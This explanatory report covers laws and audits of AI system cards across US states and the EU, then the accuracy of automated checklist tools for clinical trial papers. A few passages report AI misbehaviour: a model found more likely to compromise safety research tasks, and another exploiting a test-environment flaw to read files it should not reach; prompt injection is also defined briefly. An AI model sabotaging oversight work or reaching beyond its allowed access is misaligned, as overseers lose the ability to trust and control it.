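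Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something was redacted, but a developer who leaves details out by writing a shorter summary doesn't have to explain the omission, because it isn't a redaction.

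Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services, but not the public, a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant report, for up to $1 million per violation. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic facts, but they face no fine under this section if they don't.

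### New York: the same report, with room for stricter rules

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's governor signed the original version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires the same summaries as California's law and allows redactions on the same grounds. It also lets developers use a system card as the required report.

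The amendments removed the provisions that would have helped outsiders most. The earlier text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, required developers to keep records of their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the procedure. These records would have been a second source for checking a system card. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version also dropped third-party audits.

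The amended law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to carry it out. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the office receives the confidential summaries on internal use and may consider further publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to require a checklist such as STREAM without a new law. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

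### Illinois: an annual audit

The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first state law to require an independent audit. From January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the duty begins.

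The audit covers the law's entire section on frameworks and disclosure, including transparency reports as well as the framework. Auditors may see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can make them read it on site and forbid them to take notes. They report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and explain how they reached their findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

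Of the state laws, this one comes closest to the expert check at *BMJ Open*, but an auditor may not arrive until months after the developer publishes the card. The list of requirements is also short, so an auditor who finds all the required summaries has no legal ground to object that one omits the number of questions or the elicitation method.

Developers choose and pay their auditors. The law prohibits either side from having a financial interest in the other, and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has some reason to be lenient.

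Illinois also requires developers to publish the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This should help automated checkers find and compare the summaries, but it doesn't require developers to include more detail.

Lawyers disagree about when the Illinois reports begin. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 2028 as the start date, but the Act sets that date only for the framework and the audit. Wilson Sonsini says most of the law starts in 2027. The difference may not matter much in practice, since California already requires nearly the same report.

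### The European Union: a detailed report for the regulator

The EU's AI Act applies extra rules to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these are currently models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSET also notes that the Act is vague about what developers of these models must do. A Code of Practice fills in the details. Developers can sign it or show another way that they comply with the Act.

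Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must send a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The required contents resemble STREAM much more closely than the American summaries do. The report must give all results of evaluations relevant to systemic risk and describe the tasks, scoring, elicitation and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of humans. It must also describe the access and resources that internal and external evaluators received. If no independent evaluator took part, the developer must justify this.

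The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help the AI Office look for problems that scores alone would hide, such as a model that seemed incapable because it refused to answer. But if a problem affects 10% of the outputs, five samples have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing it, compared with about 4% for 30 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would first have to suspect that five weren't enough.

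Developers must provide the Model Report by the time they put the model on the market. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report first and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. Developers may redact only what national security laws require them to redact. They must also update the report, with a changelog each time, if, for example, a serious incident or a flaw in the tests materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. The American laws have no comparable rule on correcting a transparency report after release.

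The public sees much less. Signatories publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they can remove sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish even that if a model meets the Code's criteria for being as safe as an earlier one. A European regulator could therefore be able to answer most of STREAM's questions well, while a journalist has only a few paragraphs to work from.

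The Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to scrutinise the reports. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected it to cover only 5 to 15 developers, but in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and warned that its current employees were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow developments at the frontier.

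The main differences between the four sets of rules are:

| | Public | Regulator only | Enforcement and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (since 2026) | Framework; report with summaries | Summaries of risks from internal use | Attorney General; $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 2027) | Framework; report with summaries | Summaries of risks from internal use | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million |
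| Illinois (framework and audit from 2028) | Framework; report with machine-readable summaries; redacted audit | Summaries of risks from internal use | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU (enforcement since August 2026) | Summary of the Model Report, if necessary | Full Model Report | Commission; 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### What developers have promised

Developers had made voluntary commitments before any of these laws took effect. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI promised to be publicly transparent about how they assess severe risks. They made an exception where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

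Developers' safety frameworks are more specific. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all issued or revised that year. In its April 2025 version, OpenAI promised to publish, for major deployments, the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each risk category and its reasons for going ahead. In its May 2025 version, Anthropic promised summaries of its capability and safeguard assessments, without sensitive details.

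*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches passages from such documents with measures in a draft of the EU Code. The comparison can show which measures resemble something companies have already adopted, but it cannot establish that a company kept a particular promise.

In California, the Attorney General can now penalise large developers that do not follow their own frameworks. A specific promise about system cards is therefore worth more to outsiders than it used to be, but it also exposes the company to more legal risk. Developers can reduce that risk by writing vaguely or by changing the framework. They have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, so a company could weaken a promise shortly before a release and explain the change afterwards.

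### Late, missing and disputed cards

Several developers released models without a card in 2025, when no American law required one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later. The company told the news site TechCrunch that it had held the card back because the release was experimental. According to *TIME*, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in August of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

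OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would not get a card. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a card and published one only in late August. In the meantime, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

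The new laws would weaken some of these defences. New York and Illinois count a model as deployed when its developer makes it available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model (or, in Illinois, to do research). Calling a release to ordinary users experimental would probably not be enough to qualify for that exception. Companies also can't decide what counts as a frontier model, because the definition depends on computing power. But outsiders often don't know how much computing power a developer used, so they may be unable to tell whether the law required a card.

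The laws require a new report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but they leave large developers to describe in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is large enough. A developer that sets a high threshold could release many small updates without a new report, even if together they changed the model considerably.

In an early dispute under SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that did have a system card. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own against the company's wishes. OpenAI told *Fortune* that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also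 work independently for long periods. It said it believed this model could not, and that it was confident it had complied.

The dispute was about what the framework meant, so a more complete card would not have settled it. Settling it would require someone with authority to interpret the framework, which in California means the Attorney General and ultimately a court.

No authority appears to have fined a developer over a late or incomplete card. This is weak evidence of how strict enforcement will be, because California's law is less than a year old, the Commission has had its powers for four months, and penalties in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect.

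### How a similar duty worked for clinical trials

American medicine has had mandatory disclosure for much longer. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day from sponsors who do not post results.

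At first, few complied. Anderson and colleagues (2015), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, examined about 13,000 trials completed between 2008 and 2012 that the law probably covered. Only 13.4% had reported results within a year. New regulations that took effect in January 2017 clarified which trials had to report.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *The Lancet*, then studied 4,209 trials that had to report under the clearer rules. Of these, 1,722 (40.9%) reported on time and 2,686 (63.8%) reported at all. Companies were more likely to comply than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and sponsors with many trials complied more often than those with few.

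The two studies covered different trials, so the rise from 13.4% to 40.9% does not measure the effect of the new regulations. The later figure still shows that most sponsors missed a clear legal deadline despite the risk of large fines. The FDA had not fined anyone when DeVito and colleagues published their study. It issued its first formal notice of noncompliance to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed.

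DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results because sponsors had to register their trials, so anyone could look up a trial and check whether its results were overdue. A late system card is just as easy to spot, because the model's release date is public. But the AI laws do not require developers to register individual safety tests in advance, so if a test goes badly and the developer leaves it out of the card, outsiders have no registry entry showing that it is missing.

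## What audits of system cards have found missing

Several groups of researchers have scored system cards and other documents from AI developers for completeness. They found that developers usually name the tests they ran and give the scores, but often omit details that readers need to interpret the scores, such as how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. The most detailed audit, which uses STREAM, covers cards from spring 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since then.

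### Three cards scored with STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti scored the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these cards between April and June 2025, before STREAM came out, so a gap does not mean a developer ignored the standard. The cards were among the most detailed of their time. Some other developers had published no card for their flagship model, or had written too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison.

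Two researchers independently scored most of the tests and noted the passage behind each judgement. Only one did this for the Gemini card, for lack of time. All three researchers then discussed the results, settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote and invited the companies to object. All three had helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion meant, but the audit cannot show whether outsiders would reach the same verdicts. The researchers expect reasonable people to disagree with some of them.

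The table counts a criterion if the card satisfied it at least partly:

| Card and test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|
| o3, questions on laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4, best-documented test | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-documented tests | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| Best result for each criterion from any of the cards | 16 of 23 (70%) |

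(At most 23 of STREAM's 28 criteria can apply to one test.)

The last row describes a hypothetical card that combines the best reporting from all three. It would fully satisfy eight criteria and partly satisfy another eight. With half points for partial reporting, it would earn 12 of 23 points (52%), so even the best reporting of spring 2025 was far from complete by STREAM's standard.

The imaginary card still does much better than any real one, so developers left out many details that a competitor had published. Reed and colleagues note that some of these gaps are easy to close. A developer who uses a published benchmark can often copy the number of questions or the experts' scores from the paper that introduced it.

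No card met any of the remaining seven criteria, even partly. For example, no card gave an example question from a test, described the elicitation in full, or stated concretely which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic came closest on the last point because it published a threshold for each test, but it did not explain how results above and below the thresholds would combine into a higher or lower risk level.

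### How an omission changes the meaning of a score

The o3 system card shows that one detail can change how readers interpret a result. OpenAI used the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find the problem in a laboratory procedure. It reported 59% for both o3 and the older model o1, so a reader would conclude that virology skills had not improved.

OpenAI had used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest the easier format was saturated, meaning both models were already scoring about as high as it allowed.

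OpenAI could not have known of this recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the card came out. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The card named the format but did not explain how that choice could affect the result, and few readers would have noticed the omission.

Reed and colleagues contrast this with ProtocolQA, where they find that OpenAI flagged its change to the test "very clearly". McCaslin and colleagues criticised OpenAI for not explaining the same change clearly, although the two papers share three authors. Both judgements can be right, because a card can announce a change clearly but describe it poorly. A scorer's verdict then depends on whether they are judging the announcement or the description.

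The Gemini card had a more serious gap because Google compared the new model only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that it had improved, but not whether it was capable enough to be a concern. Reed and colleagues compared its scores with those of human experts in published papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests, and its scores on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error of theirs. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts answered in a harder format than it did.

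The Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cards all included a version of the virology test. Only Google's gave confidence intervals, and it was the only one without human scores.

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. The system card describes the subject in general terms and gives no example, so readers cannot tell whether the questions require a model to recall facts or to plan a series of steps. They could look this up if the benchmark were public. A missing example therefore matters much more when the test is private, although STREAM gives its criterion for including an example the same weight in both cases.

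### Gaps across the industry

Some surveys cover more developers in less depth. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of their training data to how people use their models. It counted information from any public document, so a company could score well even if its system card disclosed little. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

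Two members of the team scored each indicator independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. If each awarded a point 30% to 40% of the time, kappa would be about 0.75 to 0.78, which is good agreement for judgements of this kind. The companies then saw their scores and could clarify or add to their disclosures. This raised the average score by 9.71 points, so the final scores partly measure how willing a company was to answer questions.

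Staufer and colleagues applied their audit card scheme to 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. The reports averaged 0.86 out of 2. They scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluation covered (1.25), and lowest on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and on the integrity of the process (0.15), which includes how the developer chose and paid the evaluators.

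The most common gaps in the three audits are:

| Information | Missing from | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | 3 of 3 cards | Reed and colleagues |
| Full description of elicitation | 3 of 3 cards | Reed and colleagues |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | 3 of 3 cards | Reed and colleagues |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 13 of 13 companies | Wan and colleagues |
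| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 12 of 13 companies | Wan and colleagues |
| Evidence that safeguards work | 10 of 13 companies | Wan and colleagues |
| Results of risk tests at the time of release | 9 of 13 companies | Wan and colleagues |
| Changes after which the results no longer hold | 20 of 20 reports | Staufer and colleagues |
| How evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or contracts | 17 of 20 reports | Staufer and colleagues |
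| Evaluators' access to the model, computing power or time | 13 of 20 reports | Staufer and colleagues |

If test questions were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce memorized answers. Without information about this overlap, readers cannot tell how much of a high score reflects ability.

Developers report much more about what their models can do than about the risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Google, which published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, is not among the four.

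Outside evaluators leave out much of the same information as developers. Seven of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored came from METR, Apollo Research or government AI safety institutes. These seven averaged about 1.0, against 0.8 for the developers' reports, but all scored zero on integrity. Readers who use an independent report to check a system card will therefore often not learn who paid for the work or whether a contract limited what the evaluators could publish. Three developers' reports scored above zero on integrity, but they mostly described the contracts of people who took part in human baselines, not those of the evaluators.

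A company's grades can also vary widely between documents. Four documents from Google DeepMind averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, so the grade for one card is a poor predictor of the grade for the developer's next one.

A high overall share of completed fields can hide gaps in safety information. Staufer also led an update of the AI Agent Index, a survey of products that carry out tasks with some independence. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the researchers found no public information for 198 of 1,350 fields (15%), and that these gaps were concentrated in two categories, one of them safety. Only four agents had their own system card. A card for the underlying model is not a substitute, because an agent's tools, memory and planning also affect its safety.

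Reporting on social impacts is also sparse. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 reports for seven kinds of impact. 50% of the reports had no evaluation of the best-covered kind, and 92% had none of the worst-covered kind.

### Whether disclosure declined in 2025

The average score on the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two averages can't be compared fairly because the team rewrote most of the index in between. Wan and colleagues still conclude that earlier progress has reversed, and the announcement from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, has the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

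Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the other 36 came from changing, splitting or merging old ones. Many became harder to satisfy. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for in the later stages of training. It also has to publish code and prompts to claim that outsiders can reproduce a test.

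Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI also joined the index in 2025, and all four scored in the bottom half. In 2024, every company in the index prepared its own report, and the companies used these reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, only seven of the 13 companies prepared a report, and the team searched for information about the other six.

Among companies scored in both editions, OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six points. This comparison removes the effect of newcomers, but not the effect of changing the questions between the two years. The stricter indicators could easily explain the small losses. The large losses are harder to explain that way, although Mistral also did not prepare a report in 2025.

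Some facts do point to a real decline. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. The number of companies that agreed to prepare a report fell from 14 of the 19 that the team contacted to 7 of 23. At least some companies therefore became less open, but the drop from 58 to 40.69 doesn't show by how much. Scoring the 2024 documents on the 2025 indicators would give a better estimate.

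### Cards and grades from 2026

The Norwegian research institute Simula conducted a more recent audit. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The review is qualitative, and the published summary gives no completeness score.

Simula's main criticism is that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest results, because they depend on Anthropic's internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. Simula found similar practices at other companies. At the time, a US export-control order had led Anthropic to shut the models down, so outsiders could not test them at all and the card was almost the only evidence they had.

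Simula also says the card reports three bad results quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. One is a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The others are weaker protection against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and worse handling of self-harm risk.

A completeness score would not reflect this problem, because the results are in the card and a scorer would count them as reported, however hard they are to find. Simula's complaint about emphasis is a matter of judgement, and another reader might find the headline fair. But someone who reads only a card's summary could get a much better impression than the full text supports.

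Comparing a card with earlier cards from the same developer can also reveal details that have disappeared. Simula found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some information about training data contaminated with test questions, though it still rated Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and Google on this topic. A scorer who read only the new card, or compared it only with competitors' cards, might have missed the decline.

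Other gaps are outside the safety sections. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. STREAM's criteria cover none of these, so a card could omit them all and still meet every criterion.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers the broadest comparison of companies from this year. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3. Two of the areas bear on disclosure:

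| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B− | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F |
| xAI | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| Mistral | D− | F |

These grades are a poor measure of whether a system card is complete. "Information sharing" includes whether a company has signed voluntary commitments, how it lobbies on safety laws and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. "Risk assessment" includes how openly companies describe their elicitation, which is close to a STREAM criterion, but also whether they run controlled trials with people and pay outsiders to find flaws. Reviewers could weigh the indicators in each area as they chose, and the published grade is an average of their grades.

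The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work when companies control what they disclose. An F for risk assessment could mean that a company did no tests, or that it did tests and published nothing. The institute also had to assume that official reports were truthful.

### A few STREAM criteria applied to current cards

The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an idea of how a current card compares with those from 2025. The assessment below is the author's own reading of five criteria for one test, the virology questions, without a second scorer. It covers only whether the card addresses each criterion, not whether it earns half or full credit.

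| STREAM criterion | What the card provides | Addressed? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons | Yes |
| Result that would indicate a dangerous capability | A score of at least 0.221 | Yes |
| Version of the model | Stated for each test | Yes |
| Changes to the standard test | Scores of two older models on the original and the modified test | Yes |
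| Human performance | The experts' average, 0.221 | Yes |

The last two rows cover the kind of information whose absence made the o3 and Gemini results hard to interpret. These rows do not prove that Anthropic has improved, since its 2025 card already included human scores for the virology test and thresholds for individual tests. Five criteria with clear answers also do not justify an overall score. A full audit would have to examine the criteria that all three cards failed in 2025, especially elicitation.

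The criterion on model versions is harder to apply when a developer uses one version's results as evidence about another. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) generally treats that model's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power for each answer. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that the difference could materially affect the risks. OpenAI discloses this substitution, but readers assessing Pro's risks have to check which version was used in each test.

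Cards can also contain important facts that earn no credit under STREAM, which covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. In the summary of its September card, Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. The company rates the incident as low in severity and says it is sharing this for transparency. The summary omits the partner's name, one of the details that Staufer and colleagues want reports to include.

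### How far these findings apply to other cards

None of the audits used a random sample. Reed and colleagues chose companies with unusually detailed cards, so their results probably overstate how much the average developer disclosed in spring 2025. They also examined only three cards. Even if they had picked those at random, finding a detail in none of them would be statistically compatible with up to 71% of all cards containing it.

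Larger samples can contain less information than their size suggests, because developers reuse text and follow the same habits from card to card. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 model cards on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as labour conditions, and found that disclosure differed mainly between families of models. Ten cards from one developer may therefore provide little more information about the industry than one card. Surveys that use language models as scorers, such as *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), have the same problem, however many documents they process.

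A complete system card can still describe a poor test, just as a complete trial report can describe a weak trial. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present high completeness scores as evidence of good testing, a practice they call "safetywashing".

These audits also cannot show whether adopting a checklist leads to fuller cards. The closest evidence comes from the Transparency Index, which covers only 13 companies. Those that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the others, but, as with journals that endorse CONSORT, they may already have been more open. Their advantage also came mostly from indicators on topics such as usage policies, not from fuller reports of safety tests.

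### Why developers leave things out

Reed and colleagues can only guess why they found these gaps. Developers may worry that example questions would reveal dangerous information or end up in the training data of later models. A full account of elicitation could help attackers or competitors. Developers may also prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than commit in advance to which results would change their minds.

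Reed and colleagues propose a compromise for each of these concerns. A developer can publish one example question with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI did in an earlier study. It can show the full elicitation details to an independent body that publicly attests to them. And it can publish an indicative set of warning results without promising to follow it mechanically.

Of the companies that declined to take part in the Transparency Index, one said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company that sells to businesses. The results give little support to the third company's argument, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers.

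Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for withholding some information the index covers. Security can be a good reason, but companies can still disclose some information on sensitive topics. For example, Anthropic and Google both published enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that indicator.

Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts from companies, non-profit organisations and government, one of whom gave more ordinary reasons for omissions. This expert, who develops evaluations and writes reports on them, said that reports often omit how evaluators were selected and trained because the writers are short of time or believe that the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work.

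Commercial incentives probably also matter. Wan and colleagues point out that high capability scores help sell a model, while disclosing risks could expose a company to lawsuits. Copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their training data. But these incentives cannot explain all the differences between companies. IBM earned every point for describing the data, computing power and other resources used to build its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

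How to fix an omission depends on why it occurred. If a developer forgot to state the number of questions, a checklist or a reader's request should be enough. If the developer is withholding its elicitation method so that attackers can't copy it, repeating the request will not help, and independent attestation is more promising. Readers could distinguish the two cases more easily if developers marked each item they had deliberately withheld and gave the reason.

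## How accurate automated checkers are on medical papers

Language models can find most of the items missing from a trial report when they are asked to judge every checklist item, but many of the items they flag are in the paper. They did much worse in a study that asked them only to list the missing items. Published accuracy figures often don't reflect these differences, because a checker can score well without finding any omissions.

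### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose that 100 checklist items apply to a set of papers, and that the authors reported 80 of them and left out 20. One checker answers "reported" every time. Another flags 16 of the 20 missing items but also raises 16 false alarms:

| | Always answers "reported" | Flags 32 items |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for omissions | 0% | 80% |
| False alarms | 0 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
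| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 score for reported items | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| F1 score for missing items | 0 | 0.62 |

The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of a checker's positive answers that are right, with recall (R), the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A checker's score depends on whether "reported" or "not reported" counts as the positive answer. Researchers often choose "reported", which means a checker that never flags an omission can score higher than one that finds most of them.

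Real trial reports are close to this example. In *SPIRIT-CONSORT-TM*, Jiang, Vorland and colleagues (2025) found that authors reported 75.6% of the CONSORT items in 100 trial reports. A checker that always answered "reported" would be about 76% accurate on these reports.

### How checkers work

Early checkers used hand-written rules, such as searching for certain words. One of them, CONSORT-NLP, fills in a CONSORT checklist for a trial report. Wang, Schilsky and colleagues (2020) developed it with 158 articles and reported in *Development and Validation of a Natural Language Processing Tool* that its accuracy was above 90% for 28 of the 30 items it fully covered.

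Later checkers learned from labelled examples. For the CONSORT-TM dataset, researchers labelled every sentence in 50 trial reports with the CONSORT items it addressed. Jiang and colleagues then built a larger dataset of 200 articles (100 trial protocols and the 100 reports of their results), using 83 items from CONSORT and SPIRIT. They used it to train a model that predicts which items each sentence addresses. If the model finds no sentence in the paper for an item, the checker marks that item as missing. The model's F1 score was 0.742 for single sentences and 0.865 for whole articles.

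This design makes omissions easy to overlook, because one wrongly labelled sentence is enough to make a missing item look reported. The articles average about 261 sentences. If a classifier wrongly assigned an item to one sentence in a thousand, independently each time, it would miss the omission in 23% of the papers that lacked the item (1 − 0.999²⁶¹). The classifier also accepts any sentence on the right topic, so a bare statement that staff concealed the allocation could count as reporting the item, even if the paper never explained how they did it.

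Newer checkers use a general language model. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, gave the model the entire article and one CONSORT item at a time. Each time, they asked it to write out its reasoning, answer "met" or "not met", and rate its confidence.

Some checkers must also quote the passage that reports the item, so an editor can confirm a verdict of "reported" in seconds by finding the quotation in the paper. A verdict of "missing" has no quotation, so to confirm it the editor has to search the paper for the item.

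*SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* (Jiang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A sentence classifier first picks out the relevant passages, and GPT-5 then answers 119 narrow questions about them, at a cost of $1.45 per article. Many of these questions split up a checklist item, much as the IICARus team split up ARRIVE. For example, if a trial stopped early, separate answer options cover why it stopped and who made the decision.

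### Tools for animal studies and general rigour

Some tools check a few basic points in any biomedical paper. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* introduced SciScore, which checks whether a paper follows six recommendations that most guidelines share and whether readers could identify key materials.

In *Use as directed?*, Eckmann, Barnett and colleagues (2026) compared SciScore with ten other tools on nine criteria, mostly using a random sample of 1,500 open-access papers. When the tools disagreed about a paper, a person decided which answer was right without knowing which tool had given which answer. When they all agreed, the team accepted their answer, and checked 100 such papers for each criterion to estimate how often these shared answers were wrong.

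SciScore was the best of three tools at detecting statements about blinding, with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 scores for randomisation ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, perhaps because authors also use "random" in other senses. F1 measures how well a tool finds statements that exist. It does not count papers that the tool correctly identifies as having no such statement, so it does not measure what share of omissions the tool catches.

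A checker can also raise a false alarm when the information is in a part of the paper it doesn't read. Some papers gave their inclusion and exclusion criteria only in a flow chart, which the text-based tools could not read. Combining these tools with one that recognises flow charts raised the F1 score from 0.91 for the best single tool to at least 0.95.

For animal research, *Risk of bias reporting in the recent animal focal cerebral ischaemia literature* tested a text-matching tool against human readers on 918 papers about stroke, and it does give results for both kinds of paper:

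| Item | Papers with the item that the tool recognised | Papers without it that the tool flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 100% | 67% | 87% |
| Blinded assessment of the outcome | 99% | 77% | 90% |
| Sample size calculation | 26% | 99% | 95% |

The tool failed to flag a third of the papers that did not report randomisation. It was most accurate on sample size calculations, but it missed about three quarters of those that were reported. The figures imply that only about 5% of the papers included a sample size calculation, so a tool that always answered "missing" would also have been about 95% accurate.

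The same tool had recognised every sample size calculation in an earlier set of papers on animal models of psychosis, so its success in one field did not reliably predict how it would perform in another.

### How many missing items language models catch

Srinivasan and colleagues tested their item-by-item method on the 50 trial reports in CONSORT-TM. They published precision and recall only for reported items, but readers can calculate both for unreported items because the trial reports included 74.3% of the items.

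GPT-4o mini, the model the team chose for its later analysis, identified reported items with 77% recall and 97% precision. If 743 of 1,000 items were reported, it would correctly mark 572 of them as reported and wrongly flag the other 171 as missing. It would also wrongly mark about 18 of the 257 missing items as reported and correctly flag the other 239, or 93%.

*Pragmatic Assessment of Different AI Large Language Models* (Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and Di Girolamo) tested three chatbots on 50 trial reports as first submitted to *The BMJ*, before peer review. The chatbots had to fill in a CONSORT checklist and extract the text that reported each item. One expert in trial methods provided the answers for comparison.

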